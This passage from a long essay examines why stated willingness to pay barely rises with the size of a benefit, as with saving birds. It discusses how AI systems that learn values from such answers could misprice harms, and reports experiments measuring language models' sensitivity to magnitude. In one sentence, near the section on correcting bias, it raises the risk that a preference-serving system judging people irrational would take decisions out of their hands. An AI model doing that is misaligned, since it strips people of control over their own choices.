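| | Payment for both | Sum of separate payments |
|---|---|---|
| Without the wider context | $155 | $180 |
| After considering the wider context | $163 | $165 |

The reminder nearly eliminated the gap, but the gap was already small. This explanation also can't account for the flat response to numbers, since a person thinking only about birds could still notice how many there are.

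Several of these experiments concerned safety devices or insurance, which few people would buy to feel generous. They are good evidence that flat answers can arise without moral satisfaction, but weaker evidence that it plays no part in answers about dying birds. Defenders of surveys could also accept the experiment on government cuts, because they too expect people to respond to size when a survey makes them think about it.

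*Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* offers some support for the contribution idea, because its altruism model explained payments except when they were taxes. But a motive that explains who pays more doesn't explain why payments stay flat as the benefit grows. The payments in the bird survey also weren't gifts.

### Goods that help only the buyer

If the wish to do good causes embedding, the effect should vanish for goods that benefit only the buyer. Bishop describes three studies that tested this, and all three found that the effect persisted.

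In a 1997 experiment, Ian Bateman and colleagues offered people real vouchers for a main course, a dessert or both at a local restaurant. This appears to be the coffee-and-pizza study that Carson cited. Participants judged for themselves what each voucher was worth, and a procedure devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak gave them a reason to be honest. The participant states a maximum price, and buys at a randomly drawn price if it is no higher than that maximum. Overstating risks paying more than the voucher is worth, and understating risks missing a bargain. People still valued the parts of a meal in ways that were inconsistent with their value for the whole.

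Clark and Friesen (2008), in *The causes of order effects in contingent valuation surveys*, used the same procedure for three bundles. The smallest was ten small containers of orange juice, the next added five pens and some correction tape, and the largest also added a disposable camera. Participants valued the bundles as alternatives, so buying one did not leave them with less money or less need for another. When people were buying for themselves, the order in which they saw the bundles significantly affected what they would pay.

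In a separate part of the experiment, the same goods went to charities, and the order effects disappeared. If moral satisfaction caused these effects, the reverse should have happened, since only the people buying for charity had a good cause to support. This null result could come from a small sample or noisy answers, so it doesn't show that good causes prevent inconsistency, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they cause it.

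In the third study, from 2002, Alan Shiell and Lisa Gold surveyed people on what they would pay for vaccinations. The amount people said they would pay for a vaccination still depended on whether they valued it alone or within a larger set, even when it was a purely private good. The survey was hypothetical, but the respondents had no public cause to feel good about supporting.

These studies show that embedding doesn't require a good cause, but they don't show how much of the effect remains without one. The inconsistencies in the two experiments were statistically significant, which is a much weaker finding than the ninefold gap in the Vancouver survey. They also concern how a good's value depends on its place in a list or package, which is the second half of the embedding effect and separate from the flat response to numbers.

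The most relevant evidence on numbers is Jones-Lee and colleagues' study of road injuries, in which payments rose only slightly when the benefit tripled. Baron points out that the study concerned safety devices, a private good, so moral satisfaction is an unlikely explanation. A general weakness in handling quantities would explain this result, the bird results and the 1979 ratings of deaths. Moral satisfaction could still flatten the response to birds further.

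### Making the payment real

Surveys that stress that nobody will really pay tend to produce higher figures than real transactions for the same good. Economists call the difference hypothetical bias. Survey designers try to remove it by asking consequential questions, where respondents believe their answers may affect both the policy and what they pay. The survey therefore describes a decision the government is really considering and a tax it could really collect. According to Bishop, several studies since 2006 suggest that hypothetical bias disappears when questions are consequential and give people no reason to misreport.

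A strong objection to the idea that respondents get good feelings for free is that their answers might affect policy. Someone who would enjoy voting yes to a $30 tax, but would not actually pay $30, then risks a real bill. The bird survey gave shoppers some reason to think their answers mattered, because it told them the government was considering the rule on nets. But they may well have doubted that a form filled in at a shopping mall would change the price of petrol.

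The objection applies only if respondents get the feeling for free, because someone who is buying the feeling will still pay for it when the money is real. Exaggeration and a flat response may also be separate problems. Studies of hypothetical bias concern how high payments are, and a survey could get the average right while its answers barely rose with the size of the benefit. In Chung's Amazon experiment, real donations were much smaller than hypothetical ones, yet both rose with the area of forest protected.

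Consequential surveys usually ask for a yes-or-no vote, and the evidence on whether voting makes people more sensitive to the size of the benefit is mixed. Baron cites a large survey by McFadden in which votes on protecting wilderness were no more sensitive to the number of areas than open-ended answers. Bishop cites a 2006 study by Bateman and Roy Brouwer in which votes passed a scope test and open-ended answers failed.

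### A tonne of carbon for €2 or €100

In *Giving in a Large Economy*, Diederich and Goeschl (2011) tested how people respond to the price of doing good when the money is real. Their field experiment at Heidelberg University offered 2,440 German internet users a choice between cash, in a random amount between €2 and €100, and a one-tonne cut in carbon emissions. The researchers would make the cut by cancelling a permit in the European Union's carbon market. Each person had a 1-in-50 chance of having their choice carried out.

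Of the participants, 382 people, or 15.7 per cent, chose the carbon cut. In the study's simplest statistical model, about 21 per cent would choose it when the cash was €2 and about 12 per cent when it was €100. The price elasticity was −0.25, so a 1 per cent rise in the price lowered the share of contributors by about a quarter of a per cent. A day that was 1°C warmer raised the chance of contributing by about as much as a €4 price cut.

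The experiment varied the price of doing good and kept the amount of good the same, so it is not a scope test. In a footnote, Diederich and Goeschl suggest that people who ignore quantity when they state a value may also ignore price when they make a real choice. The weak response to price also fits a warm glow that grows with the sacrifice. Someone who cares only about emissions gets the same tonne of emissions cuts for €2 or €100, so a higher price can only discourage them. But if giving up €100 feels nobler than giving up €2, that feeling offsets some of the extra cost.

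Permits cost about €15 at the time, so someone who cared only about emissions could have taken €100 and used it to cancel six tonnes. Yet some people chose the single tonne at every price range, including the highest. Most of them may not have known they could do this, since only about a fifth of participants thought private individuals could buy permits.

Other features of the experiment make warm glow a less convincing explanation. About four in five people turned down the carbon cut even when they were offered only €2 instead, so feeling they had helped can't have been worth much to most of them. And because the chance of winning was only 1 in 50, giving up a €100 prize cost just €2 on average, which may be why price mattered so little.

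The participants' excuses suggest that moral feelings do affect real choices. About a quarter of those who took the cash said that they could cut emissions more cheaply in some other way. People offered small sums were more likely to say this, even though a cheaper alternative is easier to find at €100 than at €2, which suggests that it was often not their real reason. Diederich and Goeschl suggest that refusing to help is more shameful when helping would cost little, so people offered small sums had more reason to look for an excuse. Avoiding shame differs from buying satisfaction, although both depend on how people feel about their own conduct.

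### Varying the feeling and the size together

None of these studies varied both the moral satisfaction on offer and the size of the benefit. *The Price of Warm Glow* has a useful method for studying the first. It addresses why many people volunteer their time when a gift of money would do more for the charity. It measures warm glow by the extra income people sacrifice to give in the way they prefer, when the charity receives the same amount either way. This avoids relying on what people say about their motives, but it doesn't show how the feeling changes with the number of people or birds helped.

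One way to combine the two would be to use up some of the satisfaction beforehand. Researchers could ask half the participants, chosen at random, to make a real donation to a cause of their choice, such as a food bank. Everyone would then consider a real programme to save either 2,000 birds or 200,000, knowing that their answers might decide whether it went ahead and what they paid. The bird survey's averages can illustrate the predictions, on the assumption that $72 of each offer was payment for the feeling and that the earlier gift had fully satisfied the wish for it:

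| | 2,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier gift | $80 | $88 |
| After a gift, if moral satisfaction flattens payments | $8 | $16 |
| After a gift, if a tight giving budget limits payments | $40 | $44 |
| After a gift, if people turn importance into dollars | about $80 | about $88 |

The test depends on the ratio between the two columns, which rises from 1.1 to 2 only if moral satisfaction had been hiding a response to the number of birds. A fall in payments after the gift would prove little, because people with a fixed budget for good causes would also offer less. If the ratio stays at 1.1, the flat response has some other cause, and the adding-up test could help show whether people place little value on the extra birds or neglect the number.

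The groups would have to be larger than those in the bird survey, which were too small to detect a gap of this size, although smaller offers would probably vary less. Even a clear result in favour of moral satisfaction might not fully explain the flat response. On these figures, people who had no wish for moral satisfaction would still pay only twice as much, $16 instead of $8, to save a hundred times as many birds, which is a scope elasticity of 0.15.

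## What an imitating AI would learn under each reading

Researchers still disagree about why payments stay flat, and the reason matters for an AI system that learns what people value from surveys like the one about birds. Suppose such a system has to weigh a project that would kill a million birds, and so needs a price for those deaths. How wrong its price would be depends partly on why the shoppers answered as they did, and partly on what the system's designers had it learn from the answers.

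### Copying answers and inferring preferences

In the simplest case, an imitating AI learns to reproduce human answers, choices or approvals. From the bird survey it would learn that the average shopper offers about $80, and it would predict about $80 again for 50,000 birds. That is probably a good forecast of what people would write on the form, but using it as the value of the birds is a mistake.

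Other systems try to work out what people care about and then act on it. The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much that person wants them. Researchers often prefer this to copying when a system has to outperform people or work in unfamiliar settings (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). This inference requires an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. The usual assumption is that people mostly choose well and make random mistakes, with large mistakes rarer than small ones.

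Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many people, but neglecting the number of birds pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. A system that allowed only for random mistakes would take the flat answers as evidence that additional birds are worth almost nothing, and more such answers would make it more confident. It would arrive at the same price as the copying system, but it would treat that price as a measure of what people want and apply it to decisions that the survey didn't cover.

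The bird data also fit the standard theory badly. Desvousges and colleagues found that age, hunting, attitudes and similar characteristics explained little of the variation in payments. They suggested that people may arrive at such figures differently from the way economists assume. Average payments hardly differed between the three groups, but the way payments depended on these characteristics differed by more than chance would explain. A system that learned from one group who pays most, and why, might therefore be wrong about the other two.

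Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that lies between copying and inferring. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to score well. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that this assumes the preferences people express reflect what they intend. If a rater thinks $80 sounds reasonable for 2,000 birds, and a week later thinks the same for 200,000, the model would learn both prices.

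### Wrong by what standard?

Calling a price wrong requires a standard, and researchers who want AI systems to share human values often leave that standard vague. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they do not define. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces this habit to theories of rational choice and says the habit dominates both theory and practice. At least three standards could be used to judge the price put on the birds, and they don't always give the same answer.

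One is people's considered values, meaning what they would say after thinking it through with the numbers in front of them. Nobody can observe these directly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) groups methods for removing biases from human feedback with older philosophical ideals, such as the judgement of a perfectly informed observer, and notes that no real person can reach that observer's point of view. A researcher could still get closer to considered values by showing shoppers all three numbers and asking whether they stood by their answers.

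Another standard, which economists use in cost-benefit analysis, is the total that all households would pay, whatever their reasons. By this standard, the value of a bird depends on the size of the population. If each household would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, the implied value per bird is $4 million in a country with 100 million households and $40,000 in a country with one million. The total rises in proportion to the number of households, even though each household's answer barely changes with the number of birds.

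The third standard counts each unit equally, so saving 200,000 birds is worth a hundred times as much as saving 2,000. This is a moral view, and many of the people surveyed may not hold it. More people hold it about human lives than about birds.

The right standard also depends on the system's job. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, apply economists' tests of survey answers to language models. They argue that a person whose values fail a scope test may simply have cognitive limits, whereas an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers strictly more has made a mistake. They call matching human answers "a weak substitute" for knowing the truth, because those answers are uncertain and a model could reason well without reproducing them. They add that passing the tests shows only that answers are coherent. A system that forecasts survey results should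 therefore reproduce people's nearly flat willingness to pay, but one that advises a government needs a reason to do so.

### The verdict for each reading

If the shoppers were buying moral satisfaction, the $80 they offered was for a feeling. An AI that copied their answers could help a charity predict donations, but it could not help a government decide how many ponds to cover. People who were really willing to pay $500 for the survival of 200,000 birds would presumably have offered more than $88, so the answers suggest an upper limit on what the birds are worth to the average household, but no lower limit. The price the AI copies is therefore probably too high, by the standard of people's own values, for every number of birds.

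If the shoppers were expressing an attitude, the dollar figure doesn't even set an upper limit on what the benefit is worth to them. In the seabird study, people who first saw $400 offered seven times as much as people who first saw $5, so an imitating system would learn whatever amount the researchers' starting figure had prompted. Payments, ratings of importance and political support ranked public issues in much the same way, so the system could still learn that people care more about rain forests than about Spanish moss. But it would need another source to learn how many dollars or birds that difference is worth. If people also judged the whole set of birds by one oil-soaked bird, the number of birds hardly affected their answers, and no analysis of those answers alone can recover what they think of the number.

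Warm glow is a real benefit on Andreoni's account, but if nobody will actually make a gift, analysts have to subtract it before they multiply by 100 million households. Suppose again that $72 of each payment is glow. Without it, the national value of saving 2,000 birds falls from $8 billion to $800 million, and the value of saving 200,000 falls from $8.8 billion to $1.6 billion. A system that learned only the total payments can't make this correction, because an $80 answer doesn't show how much of it is glow. Nunes and Schokkaert's attempt to separate glow from the rest of the payment in Portugal suggests that even people with good data on motives would find it difficult.

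The most hopeful reading is that the surveys were poor. If vague or hurried questions hid people's response to size, better data would reduce the error, as when Hanemann's shoppers offered clearly more for 10 per cent of the birds than for 1 per cent. But a system that learned from every available survey would also learn from the weak ones, including the bird survey, which is among the most famous. The system's designers would have to decide which surveys to trust, perhaps using the design checks that Carson, Flores and Meade recommend, which don't depend on the results.

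The remaining possibility is that additional birds are worth little to people. The copy then matches what people want and gives the correct national sum. Someone who counts every bird equally can still object, but to human values rather than to how the system learned them. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad distinguish the technical problem of getting AI systems to act on given values from the normative problem of choosing those values, and write that researchers have given the normative problem relatively little attention. A perfect copy solves only the technical problem. The objection is strongest where the price leaves out someone's interests altogether, and a household's payment for ducks leaves out the ducks' own interests, since it measures only how much people care about them.

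An AI that imitates people's valuations accurately may do so only over a limited range of losses. Someone untroubled by the loss of 200,000 birds out of 8.5 million might care a great deal about losing all of them. The survey had no question about losing them all, so an AI that had learned only from the survey would have no way to predict that reaction.

### A $4 million bird

The errors are easier to see in national totals. If each of 100 million households offered the survey's average sum, the birds would be worth this much:

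| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average household payment | $80 | $78 | $88 |
| National total | $8 billion | $7.8 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Value per bird | $4 million | $390,000 | $44,000 |

A system that chose projects by these prices would rather save 4,000 birds through two programmes than 200,000 through one.

The usual worry about scope insensitivity is that large harms will be priced too low. If every bird counts equally, whether this happens depends on what one bird is worth. If each is worth $100,000 to the nation, the copied price for 2,000 birds is 40 times too high, and the price for 200,000 is less than half what it should be. At $100 per bird, both prices are far too high, and a flat national total of $8.2 billion would be about ten times too high even for the loss of all 8.5 million waterfowl in the flyway.

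A flat price therefore overvalues harms below a certain size and undervalues harms above it. That size is the flat total divided by the value of one unit, or 82,000 birds at $100,000 each and 82 million birds at $100 each. For human deaths the threshold would be much lower. If households offered the same flat $82 to prevent deaths in an accident, and preventing each death were worth $10 million, the copied price would be too low for any accident that killed more than 820 people.

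### Three curves through the same answers

A system that has learned from three numbers of birds will still produce a price for any other number. To do so it has to extend a pattern, and the bird survey doesn't show which pattern to extend. Three simple curves all pass close to the averages:

| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds | 8.5 million birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | $80 | $78 | $88 | not asked |
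| Standard error | $11 | $8 | $10 | |
| Flat: always $82 | $82 | $82 | $82 | $82 |
| Straight line: $78 plus $0.00005 per bird | $78 | $79 | $88 | $503 |
| Logarithmic: $80 plus $4 for each tenfold increase | $80 | $84 | $88 | $95 |

The standard error shows how much an average would typically vary if the researchers repeated the survey with new shoppers. Every curve comes within $6 of every average, and every gap is smaller than the standard error, so sampling noise alone could explain the gaps. The data therefore give no reason to prefer one curve to another.

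For the whole flyway, though, the birds would be worth $8.2 billion across 100 million households on the flat curve, $9.5 billion on the logarithmic curve and $50.3 billion on the straight line. The curves also give different values for saving one more bird when a programme already saves 200,000, which a planner needs to know to decide how many ponds to cover. That value is zero on the flat curve, about $870 on the logarithmic curve and $5,000 on the straight line.

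The straight-line estimate of $503 is also very uncertain. The difference between the smallest and largest groups was $8, but given the standard errors, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −$21 to $37. Extending that range to 8.5 million birds gives household payments from well below zero to about $1,700.

A fourth group of shoppers, told about a million birds, would have helped identify the right curve. The straight line predicts an average of $128 for this group, the logarithmic curve $91 and the flat curve $82. With about 280 people in the group, researchers could probably have distinguished the straight line from the other two curves, but not those two from each other. Knowing the right curve would still not explain why people answered as they did.

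Better surveys would not remove the problem of extending the pattern either. Start from $80 for 2,000 birds and suppose that the scope elasticity stays constant. The payment for 8.5 million birds, 4,250 times as many, is then

$80 × 4,250^e

where e is the elasticity. This gives about $425 if e is 0.2 and about $5,200 if it is 0.5. Those are the two minimum values that Burrows and colleagues suggested for an acceptable survey, so a survey at either threshold could count as a success, yet the two would imply prices that differ twelvefold. Few households would really pay $5,200 a year for waterfowl, which suggests that an elasticity measured over a small range will not hold over a large one.

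### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

It might seem that a system could identify the right reading if it observed enough human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can't. They split a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. The observed behaviour π is the result of applying one to the other:

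p(R) = π

A system sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Many pairs fit. For the bird survey, all of these would produce the same answers:

| What people want (R) | How they turn it into an answer (p) |
|---|---|
| A small rescue, with little value in a larger one | They answer accurately |
| Every bird saved, each counting equally | They neglect the number |
| Nothing in particular | They write about $80 whatever they want |
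| The birds to drown | They always do the opposite of what they want |

Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the system already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation wouldn't help. Without some assumption about the planner, any policy the system follows has at least half the worst possible regret under some possible set of human wants.

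When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. A planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself, so it is among the simplest that fit. Reversing both the wants and the planner, as in the last row of the table, adds almost nothing to the length of the program. A search for the simplest explanation could therefore conclude that people want nothing, and it can't distinguish what they want from the exact opposite.

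They argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of human wants and biases is much longer. One of their examples is an experiment by Dan Ariely and two colleagues, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for ordinary goods. A full account would have to include this bias and also explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it was in each person. Similarly, a system would need to learn both that people tend to neglect the number of birds and how much each shopper neglected it.

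Nobody seriously believes that the shoppers wanted the birds to drown. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. They infer that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what behaviour is reasonable, that they could not have learned from observation alone. These assumptions rule out the last two rows of the table. Deciding between the first two is harder, because Carson has defended something like the first and Kahneman something like the second.

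### What would help

Researchers can still use surveys to tell explanations apart, for example with the adding-up test. But the test's predictions rely on a theory of how people with a ceiling, or people who neglect numbers, would answer. Researchers who run it have therefore already made some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say are unavoidable.

It is reasonable to assume that people are closer to their considered values when they see several sizes side by side. Comparison also affects language models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) found that models' ratings of gains and losses became nearly proportional to the amounts when the models rated them together. However, someone still has to choose which sizes to show. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so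 anyone who learns values from preferences must pick a tiny subset, which requires some theory of what values are.

Evidence about how people reach their answers would also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. These opposite goals both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect the steps of her reasoning could tell which goal she had, provided they knew what each step referred to. Schkade and Payne's think-aloud study did something similar for the bird questionnaire, where the dollar figures alone could not have shown who had a gift in mind.

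A system could also change the situation and see how people respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that actions alone can't distinguish a user with a certain kind of fixed bias from an unbiased user in a differently scaled world. For biases that depend on a person's beliefs, such as favouring evidence for what one already thinks, a well-chosen intervention can reveal the difference. If people shrink all large numbers by the same rule, their bias looks more like the fixed kind. A person who always treats 200,000 birds as a few thousand would be hard to distinguish from someone who perceives the number accurately but thinks extra birds matter less.

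An AI that infers what people value from their behaviour can benefit from a better account of human bias, even an imperfect one. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed that a small, carefully chosen error in the model of human behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. If those assumptions hold for the amounts people offer to pay, research on why those amounts barely rise with the size of the benefit would improve what the AI learns.

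*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes estimating how rational a person is likely to have been when giving each piece of feedback, and giving less weight to feedback that is likely to be biased. This would help if some valuations rose with the size of the benefit, but it would do little if nearly all of them were flat, because few better answers would remain to learn from.

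Correcting for bias in people's answers also carries risks. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) asks whether the "true" values behind biased answers correspond to anything real, and whether someone could abuse such corrections to "remove inconvenient feedback". A developer who treated every flat answer as a mistake would overrule those Wisconsin property owners who had good reasons for offering no more for 800 wolves than for 300. Armstrong and Mindermann see a more serious danger in a system that sets out to serve people's preferences but judges those people to be irrational, because it would have a reason to take decisions out of their hands.

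### How the bird survey entered writing on AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, did most to bring the bird survey to readers interested in AI. His book chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) included a section on scope neglect. His short essay *Scope Insensitivity* (2007) opened with the survey's three groups and their answers of $80, $78 and $88.

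The essay presents valuation by prototype as the main explanation, with moral satisfaction as the alternative. It advises people who want to do good to reason with the numbers instead of relying on their feelings about one suffering bird. It doesn't mention AI, the percentages that made all three losses sound small, or the surveys that Carson and other defenders cite in reply. It does report rises in payment for wilderness areas and safer drinking water, but as further examples of how little size matters, so its readers saw only one side of the dispute. Some commenters objected that people might be thinking about their fair share of the cost.

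The essay also says that multiplying the scope usually adds a fixed amount to the payment, which gives the logarithmic curve. That may be true of other studies, but the flat curve and the straight line fit the bird averages just as well.

The examples involving human lives are harder to defend as sensible preferences. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, a health programme that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees won far more support when their camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. People apparently responded to the share of the camp that would be saved, which was 41 per cent in the smaller camp and 2 per cent in the larger one. The programme would save the same number of people in either camp, though someone could defend the preference by saying that it seemed more effective in the smaller one. A system that copied the judgement would value each refugee less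 for being in a larger camp.

Well over a hundred later posts and comments link to the essay, most of them about charity or clear thinking. One of them, *A theory of human values* (2019), connects it directly to AI. In it, Armstrong describes how a machine might combine a person's conflicting preferences into a single scoring rule. Under the heading "Scope insensitivity to the rescue?", he considers two terrible outcomes, in which people lose something precious for ever or fall far short of the highest possible total value. Someone who simply added up value could find these equally bad, but real people find the loss much worse.

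Armstrong sees a form of scope insensitivity in people who say they want to maximise total wellbeing. They don't feel that a population a trillion times larger is a trillion times better, and as the numbers grow they become more willing to trade the total for other things they value. He thinks this makes a tolerable compromise between their values easier to reach. A machine that learned from them would have less reason to sacrifice everything else for an enormous population.

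He qualifies this in two ways. If people regret their own insensitivity, he would have the machine count that regret among their preferences. He also notes that there are arguments against scope insensitivity towards beings who already exist, though he thinks people can consistently reject those arguments when deciding whether to create new ones. The ducks in the oil ponds already exist, so his defence does not clearly extend to the bird survey.

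A reader raised the moral objection to a faithful copy on a much larger scale. The reader argued that if morality consists in maximising total wellbeing, Armstrong's method would allocate only a small share of the universe's resources according to the true theory, which would be a terrible outcome. Armstrong answered that he would defer to compelling reasons for a particular moral theory, but thought it very unlikely that anyone would find them.

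His later research agenda leaves most of the work of inferring preferences to the AI system. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, people would still have to build in the right assumptions and definitions. Whether a flat answer is a mistake or a preference would be one of those assumptions.

Another reader of Armstrong's post complained that the project seemed detached from the economics literature, where researchers had argued for decades over answers that barely change with the size of the benefit. Alexander and Kling, who studies how to value environmental goods, have since approached the subject from economics. They put the questions from a published survey on water quality to language models to see whether the models would recommend paying more for a larger improvement.

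## How language models respond to size

Kling and five co-authors published the water survey in 2023. Households in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers voted on plans that would improve water quality and charge each household an annual tax for five years. Each plan covered the household's own watershed, another watershed of the same size, or the whole region, which includes the household's watershed and is about 25 times larger.

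Alexander and Kling told six models that they were advising a family of four, and had each model vote ten times at each of ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5.

Two of the models barely responded to price, let alone size. Given an income of $75,000, Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time to cleaning up a single watershed, even at $3,000 a year, and GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 per cent of the time at that price. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region below the home watershed in five of eight comparisons. In the clearest case, Sonnet 4.5's votes implied a willingness to pay of $1,620 for the home watershed and $919 for the region that contains it. The Wisconsin homeowners who offered less for all of northern Wisconsin than for their own two counties made the same kind of choice.

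Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every scope comparison that the authors could score. But the test that compares the region with the home watershed requires only that the payment does not fall. The estimated payments at an income of $75,000 show how little it rose:

| Improvement | People: home | People: region | Sonnet 5: home | Sonnet 5: region | Terra: home | Terra: region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
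| Every area one level better | $316 | $300 | $1,155 | $1,463 | $1,623 | $2,066 |
| Every area at least "Level 3" | $217 | $207 | $1,220 | $1,058 | $1,184 | $1,747 |
| Every area at least "Level 2" (cleaner) | $492 | $463 | $1,808 | $1,753 | over $3,000 | over $3,000 |

People would pay about 5 per cent less for the region than for their own watershed, although the comparison with the models is approximate because respondents' watersheds varied in size. Sonnet 5's payments fell in two of the three rows, though by no more than chance could explain. The largest rise in the table, Terra's 48 per cent, implies a scope elasticity of about 0.12 for a 25-fold increase in area. The two models that passed the test therefore responded to area almost as weakly as the shoppers in Georgia responded to the number of birds.

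The models' votes fit one possible explanation, that households care mostly about the water near them. In all 33 comparisons that Alexander and Kling could score, a distant watershed was worth less than the home one. But for a one-level improvement, Terra's votes still implied $925 for a single distant watershed, and only $443 more for the region than for the home watershed alone. Substitution would have to be very strong to make those answers consistent. Alexander and Kling did not run the adding-up test that would check this.

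The payment amounts are a separate problem for anyone who wants to use a model in place of human respondents. Sonnet 5's payments averaged about four times the human figures and Terra's about six times, and both rose much faster with income than people's usually do. The authors note that a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income discounted for distance, could pass all their tests. Wang (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, had older models (LLaMA 3.1, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1) answer an energy survey as respondents. The models did better than random guessing but not well enough for practical use.

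### How a win of £10 compares with a win of £1

Marks and Vollberg studied personal sums of money from £0.20 to £12, not birds or lives, so their results bear only indirectly on payments for public goods. Their study is a clean test of how a model's answer changes when a single number changes.

Each model read that it would pick one of two shapes, with a 50 per cent chance of winning or losing a stated sum, and rated how the outcome would feel from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The authors do not claim that models feel anything. They then fitted the curve

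rating = β × amount^ρ

where β is the rating for £1 and ρ is the exponent. The exponent works like a scope elasticity. The nine models with post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5. When they saw one sum at a time, their exponents ran from 0.01 to 0.37. A tenfold larger sum therefore raised the rating by about 2 per cent at the bottom of that range and a little more than doubled it at the top.

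The rating scale explains part of this. GPT-4o mini, which had the lowest exponents, rated a £1 win at about 48 out of 50, leaving almost no room to rate a £10 win higher. Willingness to pay has no ceiling except the household's income.

The authors also tested Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano in two other conditions. In one, the model still rated one sum at a time but could see its earlier ratings. In the other, it rated all the sums in a single list. The fitted curves give these ratings for wins:

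| | Exponent | Rating for £1 | Rating for £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, alone | 0.20 | 18 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5, earlier ratings visible | 0.56 | 11 | 40 |
| Kimi K2.5, all together | 0.96 | 5 | 42 |
| GPT-5 nano, alone | 0.16 | 27 | 39 |
| GPT-5 nano, earlier ratings visible | 0.34 | 21 | 46 |
| GPT-5 nano, all together | 0.98 | 2 | 15 |

With losses included, the exponents for sums rated together ran from 0.87 to 0.98. A list may encourage a model to spread out its ratings regardless of how it values the amounts. But the exponents also rose when the model answered one question at a time with its earlier ratings in view, so the list format can't be the whole explanation. The pattern held when price moves in a trading app replaced the gamble.

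People's valuations also change when they see several things at once, as with the coral reefs and myeloma. But the models' ratings of single sums rose far less with the amount than the usual human estimate for money implies. That estimate, an exponent of 0.88, comes from choices rather than ratings. Eight of the nine models also rated a £1 gain higher than a £1 loss, whereas people doing the same task rated the two about equally. Environmental surveys often ask about preventing a loss, so a model that rates losses lower than gains might undervalue prevention, but the study did not test this.

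The models' ratings were flat, but their choices mostly varied with the amounts. When the models chose between a sure sum and a gamble, five of the nine took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it was worth less. Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed average value less closely, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick hardly followed it. A choice always involves two amounts, so these results fit the idea that size affects responses when there is another amount to compare it with.

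A tenth model, Llama 3.1 405B, was a base model, which predicts text and has had no post-training. Its exponent was about 0.07, so the flattening doesn't depend on human ratings of a model's answers, and learning from human writing may be enough to produce it. Marks and Vollberg treat this result as preliminary because it comes from one model and an earlier wording of the prompts.

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, measured prices instead of ratings. Six older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B) decided whether a user should accept money for waiting, walking, going hungry or taking an electric shock. Llama accepted about €1 for any wait from one to five hours. Llama and DeepSeek accepted about €1 for any shock below roughly two-thirds of the user's pain tolerance. The prices stayed flat across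 these ranges even though no good cause was at stake. But the models disagreed widely, and Mixtral refused every sum for any amount of pain.

### Numbers of lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did ask models about lives. They repeatedly described two states of the world and had the model answer only "A" or "B" for the one it preferred. From many such choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, so that a wider gap between two utilities means a more reliable preference. For outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives in a particular country, they fitted

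U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

This logarithmic curve also fits the bird survey. On it, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100,000 to a million. The curve often matched the estimated utilities closely, and the paper left out of its exchange rates any good that it matched badly. For GPT-4o, the curves implied that about 10 American lives were worth one Japanese life.

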